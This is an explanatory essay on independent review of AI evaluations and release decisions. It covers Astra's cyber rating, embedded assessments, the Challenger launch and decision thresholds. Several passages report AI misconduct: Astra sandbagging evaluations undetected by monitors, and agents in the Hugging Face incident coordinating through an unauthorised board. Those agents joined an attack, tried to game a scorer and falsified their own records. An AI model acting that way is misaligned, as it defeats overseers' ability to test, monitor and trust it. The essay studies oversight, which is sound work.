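# Independent Review of AI Evaluations and the Decision to Release

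## From test results to a release decision

Before a company releases a powerful AI model, its staff run evaluations, which are structured tests of what the model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. A decision-maker, who may be a chief executive, a board or a minister, then makes the release decision, which covers whether to make the model available, to whom and under what conditions. Some developers and governments put a technical review between the tests and the decision, in which people other than the testers examine whether the results support the testers' conclusions. Most of the argument about such reviews concerns when they should happen and how far the decision-maker should have to follow them.

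On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was preparing to release. On OpenAI's scale, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if, with no human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws ("zero-days") of every severity in many well-defended real systems, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such a system given only a general goal. The latest results were only days old, and OpenAI did not claim that Astra had reached this level. The company paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, and it planned tests with government agencies and selected safety organisations. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), it would also slow Astra's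 development until it had the right safeguards.

By 1 September the evidence was stronger. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark that tests whether a model can write attacks for known flaws. Those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, so the testers built a new set of 20 serious, more recent flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra far outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the new set too, and found and used two zero-days during the test. OpenAI rated Astra Critical, a rating it had given to no earlier model. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced a broad release.

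OpenAI went ahead with the launch even though the evidence of danger had grown, because it was judging the model together with its safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests (attempts to get a model past its restrictions), against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the company at first limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. No test can show whether 91.5% is enough, so someone has to decide, and in this case OpenAI decided for its own product.

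### The steps in between

The process from test to release decision, including what happens afterwards, has six steps. Developers often merge some of them, and one group may do several.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Who usually does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | The model, or a checkpoint (a saved version from one point in its training), and a set of tasks | Scores, transcripts, examples of success and failure | The developer's testers; sometimes outside evaluators or a government institute |
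| Interpretation | The results and a threshold | A claim about the model, such as "we cannot rule out Critical" | The developer's testers and safety staff |
| Technical review | The claim, the results and the methods | A judgement on whether the results support the claim | An internal advisory group, outside evaluators or a government institute |
| Recommendation | The claim after review, and the safeguards on offer | Advice to release, test further or strengthen protections | An internal advisory group or an outside panel |
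| Release decision | The recommendation, plus commercial, legal and political concerns | A release, a refusal, a delay or a release with conditions | Executives, a board or a minister |
| Monitoring | Records of real use, incidents, new attacks | Evidence for or against the earlier claim | The developer; sometimes outside evaluators |

A test score means little without a threshold to compare it with. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) follows the structure of ISO 31000, the general international standard for risk management, in which an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk before identifying risks. (In the standard, "risk evaluation" means the later comparison of a risk with those criteria, not testing an AI model.) Fixing a threshold in advance makes it harder for a developer to reinterpret an inconvenient score, but it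 helps less if the developer also controls the threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework that contains its thresholds, although on 1 September the company still applied the definition of Critical it had given in August. Governments can also set thresholds, as US Executive Order 14409 does with a classified threshold for cyber capability.

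A high score is also stronger evidence of what a model can do than a low score is of what it can't. A model that writes a working exploit has shown that it can, but one that fails may lack the ability, may not have been tested in a way that drew the ability out, or may be holding back. OpenAI found that Astra could underperform on purpose in evaluations without its monitors detecting it. The testers saw this mostly when they told the model to evade monitoring, so the finding is evidence of Astra's ability to do this rather than its tendency to. Still, anyone who reviews a reassuring result now has to ask whether the model underperformed on purpose.

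Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company conducts reviews and recommends the level and type of safeguards. OpenAI Leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group's options range from approving deployment to asking for more evaluation or stronger protections. For major releases, executives brief the board committee on the safety evaluations, according to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*.

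An advisory body gives findings or recommendations but does not decide. It is a subsidiary advisory body if the body it advises also created it, or appoints, funds or supervises it. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is a clear example. Its role in the process is somewhat flexible. The company's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) requires a safety review before a model moves to its next stage, but adds only that determinations "may be reviewed" with the group.

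The work continues after launch. OpenAI put monitors on all outside use of Astra that involves tools, partly to catch what the tests had missed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading developers, warns that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks because developers keep changing the model and the software around it. It proposes that every finding state its assumptions and lapse when one of them fails.

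### Stages of release

Release is rarely a single event. The audience usually widens by degrees:

- Internal deployment: the developer's own staff use the model in their work.
- Trusted partners: a few outsiders, picked by name, get access.
- Limited access: anyone who passes an approval process can use the model.
- General access: anyone who signs up or pays can use it.
- Open weights: the developer publishes the model's numerical parameters, and anyone can run or alter the model on their own machines.

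A developer does not have to go through every stage, and it can hold different functions of one model at different stages, as OpenAI did with Astra's cyber functions. GPT-6 Cyber, a more specialised model, went through the middle stages. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported on 5 November that a small group of vetted customers got access first, and that all approved customers of OpenAI's tier for advanced security work would get it over the following weeks.

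Before a developer releases a model's weights openly, the model normally runs on computers that the developer controls or can cut off, so the developer can withdraw it. After an open release, nobody can recall downloaded copies, and monitoring on the developer's servers does not cover their use.

Even when a developer can withdraw access to a model, it cannot undo what people have already done with it. An exploit that a customer obtained from the model still works after the developer shuts the model off. So does a new model that an outsider trained on the original model's answers, a practice called distillation. OpenAI told reporters in November that it was seeing more groups attempt this. Models can also cause harm before release. In July 2026, OpenAI agents running a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and this harm did not depend on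 a release decision.

### Assessing a risk and managing it

Some of the six steps concern what is true of the model, and others concern what to do about it. The standard account of this difference comes from the regulation of chemicals. In the 1970s, US agencies were caught in bitter disputes over substances such as saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde, and Congress asked for a study of whether the people who estimate risks should be separate from the people who regulate them. The result was the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), widely known as the Red Book. It defines risk assessment as using facts to work out the health effects of exposure to a hazard, which means estimating how likely the harm is and how bad. It defines risk management as weighing policy options and choosing among them, taking into account engineering, economic, social and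 political concerns.

The committee split risk assessment into four steps, which apply fairly well to AI models. Hazard identification determines whether a chemical causes a given harm or, for Astra, whether the model can write exploits. Dose-response assessment determines how the chance of harm rises with exposure, and is the hardest step to apply to a model. Exposure assessment estimates how much contact people have with the chemical, before or after controls. For a model, this means establishing who could use it and which safeguards would restrict them. Risk characterisation then describes the overall risk and its uncertainty.

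This suggests that the people who review the risk should not be the ones who decide on release. An executive who has promised a launch date and also estimates the risk may let the date influence the estimate without being dishonest. Outsiders then cannot tell whether the company thought the risk was small or thought it was worth taking.

The committee wanted a clear conceptual distinction between assessment and regulatory decisions, but it advised against moving assessment into a separate organisation. It thought that separate assessors would respond less well to regulators' needs and timetables, and that the move would cause major disruption for uncertain benefits. It compared arrangements across four agencies and found no clear advantage for any one structure. Its recommendations were procedural. North (1993), a former committee member, recalled in *Issues in Risk Assessment* that it advised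 agencies to publish written assessments before making regulatory decisions and to have outside scientists review them. The Environmental Protection Agency endorsed the distinction in 1984, and EPA (2015) sorts the agency's own participants into two categories with somewhat different responsibilities.

So the Red Book is better support for separate documents and outside review than for separate institutions. But it was about public agencies, which don't earn revenue from the chemicals they approve, whereas AI developers earn revenue from their models. In *Independent Evaluations* (2024), the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) acknowledged that internal evaluations were more mature and had better access to the relevant material, but judged them unlikely to be enough because firms may be more lenient with themselves than outsiders would be.

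The line also blurs in practice. Data seldom settle a question alone, so assessors have to choose how to draw conclusions where evidence is missing, and the committee accepted that some of those choices are policy choices. OpenAI's "cannot rule out" is an example. The company could have treated a doubtful result as High until someone proved it Critical, but it chose the more cautious reading, so its finding includes a value judgement. Release plans also affect the assessment, because assessors cannot estimate exposure without knowing whether executives intend to release the model to a dozen vetted firms or to the whole public.

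### What makes a reviewer independent

Independence has three parts: money, appointment and access. A reviewer is independent to the degree that the body under review does not control them.

Money includes the fee and anything else the reviewer might hope to get from the company, such as a later contract or a job. Brundage and colleagues ask for mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and a search for ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Appointment is the power to choose the reviewer, set the terms and end the engagement. A company with unrestricted control over these choices can look for a lenient auditor, so the same proposal calls for standard terms of engagement. Access means the models, records and staff that the reviewer can reach, and without it the other parts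 do little good.

Few reviewers have all of this. A company's internal advisory group may see nearly everything, but the company pays and appoints its members. A university team testing a public product is independent of the developer but has only the access any customer has. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside assessments of AI rely on public information and public products. Developers that give outsiders more access tend to do so through individually negotiated contracts. The terms are rarely public, and the developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

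OpenAI's embedded assessments show how much independent review can depend on access. In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators have employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that level of access in September 2026. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI's post of 16 November, named four assessors (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) and set out protocols on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. Critics said the access was much narrower than Altman had promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed free to talk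 to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI answered that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

Assessors are also limited in what they can publish. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Apollo's terms, under which Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm, Apollo can report the refusal. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. The blogger also observes that none of the four assessments addresses whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. OpenAI and Transluce plan a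 further assessment for early 2027, which would include information on how evaluation results inform release decisions.

### Advice, certification and authorisation

A fully independent reviewer may still have no power over a release. The reviewer's power depends on whether they give advice, a certificate or an authorisation.

Advice is a finding or recommendation that the decision-maker may reject. The Safety Advisory Group gives advice, and so does an outside evaluator who sends a developer a list of concerns.

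A reviewer issues a certificate to attest that a model or a company meets a stated standard. The certificate does not by itself permit or forbid a release, although a customer, an insurer or a law may require it. It is only as good as the standard and the evidence behind it, and for AI both are still limited. NTIA noted that without consensus standards, an audit may involve weighing many factors rather than making a yes-or-no check. Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four levels of assurance. They place the best current practice at the lowest level, where auditors rely more on what the company tells them, and they consider the top two levels not yet feasible. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level.

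Authorisation is permission that a release requires, so the body that grants it can veto the release. The US Food and Drug Administration has this power over new drugs. A company can also require authorisation in its own procedures. OpenAI describes a "blocking" alignment evaluation that came before any internal use of Astra. For public launches, however, the safety group under the April 2025 framework made only a recommendation, which executives could reject.

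## When review should take place

A reviewer's influence depends on timing as well as formal power. An adviser may change the whole plan by reporting before anyone has decided to launch, but even a body with a veto may hesitate to use it the evening before a launch. A review can finish before the release decision, run alongside launch preparations, start after release, or continue throughout a model's life.

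### Four orders of review

If the review finishes before the decision, the reviewer can still change almost anything about the release. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a government version in which regulators decide whether to authorise a model after independent tests. If the tests don't show that the model and its safeguards are acceptably safe, regulators could require more tests, stronger safeguards or further training. Belfield would also add a review before training starts, with the developer submitting a structured case that the training run is safe enough, much as builders and operators of nuclear plants do. Reviewing before the decision delays the release, so the developer earns nothing from a finished model in the meantime, and the people it would have helped have to wait. A fixed period, such as the 30-day government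 access period that a later section covers, at least lets a developer plan for the delay. The review fails if the developer cuts it short to protect a date, or keeps changing the model after the reviewers have finished.

A review that runs alongside the launch preparations delays the release less. Reviewers test one version while engineers work on the next and sales staff talk to customers. The reviewers can still influence the safeguards and the terms of access, but they have less say over whether to release at all, because the company commits more money and reputation to the launch each week. By the time they report their findings, only small changes may be practical.

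Reviewers who start after release do not delay it, and they can study how people really use the model. They can persuade a developer to strengthen monitoring, restrict access or withdraw a model it hosts, but they cannot undo harm or recall open weights. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 after the model's release in February 2026. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared the version under review on 3 March. METR thought the report generally presented its evidence clearly, and suggested further analysis in some places. Such comments can improve the next report. A more serious finding could have led Anthropic to restrict the model, but customers had already been using it for weeks.

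In continuous review, evaluators work alongside the developer during training, internal use and release, and afterwards, so they can raise problems while they are still easy to fix. This requires permanent staff on both sides, and the evaluators may grow close to the developer's staff. There may also be no set point at which anyone must act on the findings. Apollo Research warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions.

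### How a launch date changes the decision

Suppose reviewers think there is a 30% chance that a model will cause serious harm. The harm would be a loss of 10 units, and holding back a safe model would be a loss of 1. The company then announces a launch date, and customers, investors and journalists start to expect the model. Holding back a safe model would now be a loss of 5.

| | Expected harm from release | Expected cost of holding back | Cheaper choice |
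|---|---|---|---|
| Before the announcement | 0.3 × 10 = 3.0 | 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 | Hold |
| After the announcement | 0.3 × 10 = 3.0 | 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 | Release |

The same finding no longer stops the release, although nobody has learnt anything new about the model. If *p* is the chance of harm, *H* the loss from that harm and *C* the loss from holding back a safe model, then holding the model back has the lower expected loss when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *C*/(*C* + *H*). This threshold is 1/11, or about 9%, before the announcement and 5/15, or about 33%, afterwards, so the reviewers' 30% is now just below it.

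The numbers are made up, and the example is simplified. It offers only two choices, but a real developer could also run more tests or release the model to a few customers first. It treats an irreversible disaster as just ten times as bad as a delay. It also adds everyone's losses together, although the company bears most of the loss from a delay and the public may bear most of the harm, so a company that counts only its own losses will release sooner than in the example. The example assigns no loss to holding back a dangerous model, but if breaking a promise carries a loss of 5 whether or not the model is safe, the case for release is even stronger. The reviewers' estimate stays at 30%, but in practice a deadline might lower that too.

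Delaying a release after announcing its date can cause real losses, since customers may have made plans around it, and a decision-maker can rationally take those losses into account. The company's mistake is to announce a date before the review is over. It could instead wait, or say publicly that the date depends on the result.

### Challenger and the burden of proof

The launch of the space shuttle Challenger is a well-documented example of review taking place too close to a deadline. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's solid rocket boosters, advised NASA by teleconference not to launch the next morning. The forecast was for a night well below freezing, and the engineers feared that the rubber O-rings in the booster joints would be too stiff to seal. They recommended waiting until the O-rings were at least 53°F (12°C), the temperature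 on the coldest earlier flight, when hot gas had leaked past a seal.

Their evidence was incomplete. They could not say at what temperature the seals would fail, and gas had also leaked on a much warmer flight. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers asked for a break to talk privately. During the break, a senior executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol then recommended launching, although its engineers still objected. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people aboard died.

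Normally a contractor had to show that its hardware was ready to fly. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, told the Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident for the president, that this time the engineers had to prove that a launch was unsafe. Because the data were so ambiguous, it mattered a great deal who had the burden of proof. Uncertainty would count in favour of launching if the engineers had to prove danger, but in favour of waiting if NASA and Thiokol's managers had to prove safety.

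The commission reported in June 1986 that the decision to launch was flawed. It found that Thiokol's management had changed its position at the urging of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, and against the views of its own engineers, to accommodate a major customer. The officials who made the final decision did not know about the original written advice or the engineers' continued opposition. The commission also compared all the earlier flights by temperature, including those with no damage. All four flights at 63°F or below had O-ring damage, compared with three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. The engineers and managers could have made this comparison themselves, but they were arguing the night before the launch.

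### Compressed testing at OpenAI

AI developers have faced similar complaints about rushed reviews. In July 2024, The Washington Post reported on OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o, which had launched that May. People familiar with the tests said OpenAI had squeezed its testing for catastrophic risks into about a week, and had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but recognised that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of its preparedness team said the team had completed the tests on a tight schedule, and that the company was rethinking how it did them.

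In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week with o3, compared with months for GPT-4. OpenAI told the paper that automation had made its tests more efficient and that it had balanced speed and thoroughness well. METR said in TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* that it had tested o3 in a relatively short time and only with simple scaffolds (the software that lets a model take a series of actions). It expected that more effort would have produced higher scores.

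The anonymous accounts show how some insiders saw the process, but not that either release caused harm. METR's comment is more useful because it indicates that a rushed review tends to make a model look safer than it is.

### Thresholds set in advance

A developer can keep its launch date from influencing a review by fixing the threshold before anyone sees the results. In the worked example, a developer that had written down the 9% cut-off before announcing a date would still hold the model back at 30%, however the cost of delay had since changed. Besides the threshold, the rule should state which tests count, how hard the testers must try to draw out an ability, what happens if the model crosses the threshold, and who may change the rule.

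A threshold is difficult to choose for an ability that no model has yet shown. Belfield points out that people often learn what a system can do only after the developer has trained it, or even released it, so governments have used computing power as a stand-in for danger. By 2024, the standard figure was 10²⁶ operations of training compute. This threshold can trigger a review before training begins, because a developer knows roughly how much computing power it plans to use. However, it measures the size of a training run rather than its risks.

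Sometimes a developer will have good reason to change a threshold, perhaps because a test turns out to be faulty, but the Challenger case shows the risk of allowing such changes. In 1985 NASA barred further shuttle launches until it had dealt with an O-ring problem, but its managers waived the bar for every later flight, including Challenger's last. The commission criticised the lack of any system that forced all levels of management to consider such waivers. A developer should therefore make any change to a threshold before the results come in. If it has to change one afterwards, the change should be approved by people other than those who want to release the model.

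### Stale reviews and when to start again

A review is out of date if the developer releases a different checkpoint from the one the reviewers tested. The Financial Times' article on o3 also reported that OpenAI often ran safety tests on earlier checkpoints. A former employee called it bad practice to evaluate one model and release another, while OpenAI said the checkpoints were basically identical to the models it released.

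Even late in training, a model can change in ways that affect its test results. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at the AI governance institute GovAI, notes that during one phase of o3's training, the rate at which the model voiced a suspicion that it was being evaluated rose from 2% to over 20%. A model may behave better when it suspects a test, so reviewers cannot assume that good behaviour means the same thing in a later checkpoint as in an earlier one.

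Reviewers need to test some earlier checkpoints as well as the version that the developer will release. The paper cites work by Apollo Research, which found that signs of scheming (covertly pursuing a goal that conflicts with the user's instructions) can grow during training and then disappear.

They can't repeat the whole review after every small update, so they need to agree in advance which changes matter. Charnock and colleagues suggest these triggers for a new look at internal risks:

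- a major increase in the model's capabilities
- more computing power for each answer, or access to more tools
- changes to monitoring or to what agents have permission to do
- a serious incident
- evidence that a safeguard has failed

For a public release, it makes sense for further training after the tests, weaker safeguards or a wider audience to trigger a new review as well. If reviewers approved a model on the assumption that only vetted companies would use it, that approval should not carry over to a general launch, even if the model hasn't changed. The new review can be proportionate to the change. A new tool might need a few targeted tests, whereas a much more capable checkpoint would need most of the original work again. A weakness of any list of triggers is that outsiders can't see most of them, so they have to rely on the developer to report them promptly.

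### When a review before release comes too late

The danger may start before release, because developers use their most capable models internally, often for months before the public sees them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives examples of what could go wrong in that period, such as a misaligned model setting up an unauthorised deployment inside the company or trying to corrupt its successor. These risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model, so a test of the final checkpoint would miss much of the problem.

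In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. A review tied to public release would not have covered this model. METR had already judged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that AI companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity for a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that run without human knowledge or permission.

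To catch these risks, a developer needs a review before a model's first internal use and again as the model gains permissions. The reviewers also need to be able to see the systems around the model. In 2026, two developers let outsiders try this.

### Three weeks at Anthropic and six days at OpenAI

In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic testing some of the systems that monitor and restrict the company's internal agents, to pilot this kind of assessment and look for weaknesses before anything went wrong. The evaluator found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not known about. METR said one of them would have been very hard to spot without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, which supports the case for working inside a company rather than testing its models from outside.

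The pilot was limited, as Charnock and colleagues point out. It involved one person, covered only part of the monitoring, and left any follow-up tentative. Anthropic acted quickly on some of the serious findings, but METR's report describes no formal procedure for what would have happened if the company had refused. In October, an evaluator from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring. METR reported that they also found several new vulnerabilities.

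The investigation at OpenAI in July and August had a different purpose. Two METR employees and Redwood's chief scientist wanted to understand independently how the agents had behaved in the Hugging Face attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an agreement on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The questions covered, for example, which models took part, what instructions the agents had, how they reasoned and whether they tried to hide their actions.

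The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI. The company invited them back twice, for a total of six days, and each return visit substantially deepened their understanding. They had about 285 transcripts for the first two visits, but by the end they had about 1,300, with the agents' raw reasoning. They also had 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had set up without permission, and they spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. If the investigation had stopped on schedule, it would have relied on a much smaller and more selective set of records.

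The investigators' main finding was that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated through the board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to work out how an automated scorer would grade their work. The investigators also found that at least some agents had falsified small parts of their own records, which made the evidence harder to trust.

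The investigators took no payment, but OpenAI controlled much of what they could examine. It set the dates, and Fortune (2026) reported that it had asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July. The formal period began on 26 June, but virtually all the data came from 7 July or later. The investigators could not query the main model or search OpenAI's infrastructure for themselves, though they could ask for more data. They agreed not to examine how well the safeguards worked, OpenAI's own investigation or its plans to prevent a repeat. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work, although the investigators said that no redaction removed anything important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

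The investigators also had more than a million entries to read in six days, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that some of its analysis was misleading. Even with employee-like access, reviewers who visit briefly after an incident cannot check a lot of what happened.

### GovAI's options and its case for continuous assessment

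Charnock and colleagues set out three options for how long an embedded assessment lasts. A fixed period is easy to plan, but evaluators may run out of time before they can follow up an unexpected finding. A flexible period ends when the evaluators have answered their questions to an agreed standard. This suits unfamiliar systems, but the two sides may disagree about whether the standard has been met. A continuous assessment has no end date. Charnock and colleagues also describe four ways to decide when fixed and flexible assessments happen.

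| Timing | What starts a review | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc | The developer and evaluator agree that it would be useful | Easy to set up, so it suits pilots | The developer may invite reviewers only when it expects good news |
| Periodic | A fixed schedule, such as every three months | Evaluators can check whether earlier fixes worked | The developer can prepare, and risks may change between visits |
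| Event-based | A change or incident on an agreed list | Scarce evaluators go where the risk has changed | Evaluators depend on the developer to report the event |
| Unannounced | The evaluator picks a moment within an agreed period | Evaluators see ordinary working conditions | It is hard to arrange vetting, devices and staff at short notice |

The authors recommend continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter, mainly because developers introduce new models, tools and monitoring so quickly that any gap between visits leaves some of these changes unexamined. Evaluators who stay also avoid repeated setup, get to know the systems and can check that a repair still works months later. If an incident occurs, they already have access. Where continuous assessment isn't yet feasible, the authors would accept periodic visits of flexible length, with extra visits after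 major changes, but only as a temporary measure.

Other industries already work this way. In the United States, meat companies cannot slaughter animals for human food unless a federal inspector is continuously present. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant, and bank examiners are permanently present at banks with assets above $500 billion. But these inspectors work for the government and have legal powers, whereas AI evaluators are there at the developer's invitation.

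Anthropic has taken a step in this direction. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access and would publish the results of its risk assessments. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, had promised evaluators ongoing access the month before.

The argument for continuous assessment is strongest for internal use because it has no single launch day. For a public launch, even evaluators who are always present need a point at which the developer holds the release for their findings. Otherwise they may report a problem and see the launch go ahead before anyone replies.

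### Cost, security and closeness to the host

Continuous assessment is expensive for developers, which must supply supervision, equipment and staff time, and probably more so for evaluators. Few organisations have the necessary expertise, and those that do might have to move staff from testing models before release. Charnock and colleagues expect the benefits to outweigh the costs, and note that OpenAI reported great cost and delays to its research after the Hugging Face incident. The incident shows how expensive a failure can be, but nobody yet knows how many failures continuous review would prevent.

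Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that developers also fear embedded evaluators could take trade secrets to rivals, and that they have discussed having employees watch evaluators work and barring people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The second measure would worsen the shortage of evaluators. Attackers can also target evaluators. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached no sensitive information. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators who work on site, on the developer's own computers, can pose less risk than those who reach the same systems over the internet. This is a good argument for working on site, but giving more people access still adds risk.

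The longer evaluators stay, the more likely they are to adopt their hosts' assumptions or soften a finding about people they see every day. The paper suggests that colleagues who are not embedded should periodically check the findings. Evaluators could also rotate, though each newcomer would have to learn the developer's systems. Neither remedy addresses business ties that predate the evaluation. Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* noted that the two companies already ran a joint business group and that Anthropic would pay for the work directly. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

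## How much weight reviewers' findings should carry

A decision-maker can release a model against reviewers' advice even when the review is finished in good time. Whether the decision-maker is wrong to do so depends on how reliable the review is, what else the decision-maker knows, and whether anyone's interests are distorting the reviewers' judgement or the decision-maker's. An organisation usually has to decide how much to defer to reviewers before it knows any of this about a particular model, so it needs a general rule.

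### Five rules, from a hearing to a veto

The rules in this table run from the weakest to the strongest.

| Rule | What the decision-maker can still do | What reviewers have reason to do |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is heard | Listen, release the model anyway, and later play down the warning | Argue in private, and perhaps soften findings so that the invitations continue |
| Advice is recorded | Release the model, but not deny having known about the warning | Write carefully, because others can compare the findings with what happened; perhaps warn too often, because a recorded warning protects them |
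| Departure requires reasons | Release the model after answering the findings in writing | Make findings so specific that a vague answer looks weak |
| Departure requires a higher body or a supermajority | Release the model only after persuading a board, say, or two-thirds of a committee | Save objections for serious problems, and explain them to people with less technical knowledge |
| Reviewers hold a veto | Hold back a model that the reviewers accept, but not release one that they reject | Investigate thoroughly, but lean towards refusal, because an accident would bring them more blame than a delay |

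A later section covers what a statement of reasons must contain, and another covers what happens when several bodies hold vetoes.

An organisation might require an executive to get the board's approval to release sooner than the reviewers advise, but let the executive wait longer without anyone's permission. This makes sense if a dangerous release does much more harm than a delay, though it gives the reviewers' warnings more weight than their reassurances.

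Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, argue for vetoes over military uses of AI research. They think review without power can itself do harm, because an organisation may treat a well-documented discussion of the risks as a substitute for changing its plans. Their proposed veto is narrow, with triggers set in advance, a collective decision, a right of appeal and protection against retaliation. The worry about substitution is plausible, but the paper doesn't show that vetoes work. In its toy model, a chain of six actors has an "enforceability" of about 13% without a veto and 100% with one, but the 100% is assumed.

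A veto also gives a developer more reason to look for agreeable reviewers. Ziosi and colleagues report that in many early AI audits, the developer chose and paid the reviewer. A veto held by such a reviewer could restrain the developer less than public advice from a reviewer it does not control.

### When to follow a flag

Suppose that 5% of the models that reach review are unacceptably dangerous. The review flags 80% of the dangerous models, but also 10% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, the results would be:

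| | Dangerous | Safe | Total | Chance that a model in this row is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 | about 30% |
| Cleared | 10 | 855 | 865 | about 1.2% |
| All models | 50 | 950 | 1,000 | 5% |

Most flagged models are safe, simply because there are so many more safe models to begin with. The flag still matters a great deal, since it raises the chance of danger about sixfold. Bayes' rule gives the same figure directly:

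(0.05 × 0.80) ÷ (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.10) ≈ 0.30

If the harm from releasing a dangerous model is ten times the benefit of releasing a safe one, the cutoff from the formula in the previous section is 1/11, or about 9%. The decision-maker should therefore hold a flagged model and release a cleared one. If each dangerous model released counts as 10 units of loss and each safe model held back counts as 1, this policy's total loss over the 1,000 models is 195 units, compared with 500 for releasing everything and 950 for holding everything back.

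The decision-maker may know something the reviewers do not, such as that the dangerous ability depends on a tool the released product will not include. If this evidence is sound and puts the chance of danger at 1% before the review, a flag raises it to only about 7.5%. That is below the cutoff, so the decision-maker is right to release the model. But if the reviewers had already taken the missing tool into account, the decision-maker would be counting the same evidence twice.

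A decision-maker under pressure to launch may also arrive at 1% by wishful thinking. The same calculation then gives 7.5%, but the true chance is still about 30%, so each release of a flagged model has an expected net loss of about 2.3 units. If they feel this confident about every model, they will release all 1,000 whatever the reviewers find, and the total loss will go back up to 500, the same as with no review.

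Decision-makers can't easily tell whether their own private evidence is sound or wishful, and the margin for error is small. If wishful evidence has no value, the private evidence must be sound in about 93% of departures to keep the average danger below 9%. This is an argument for having someone else check the evidence. If half of all requests to depart rest on sound evidence and a board approves all of those, it must still reject about 92% of the wishful requests for departures to be worthwhile on average.

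These figures are invented and, like those in the previous section, leave out the choices between release and refusal.

### What economists' models of advice predict

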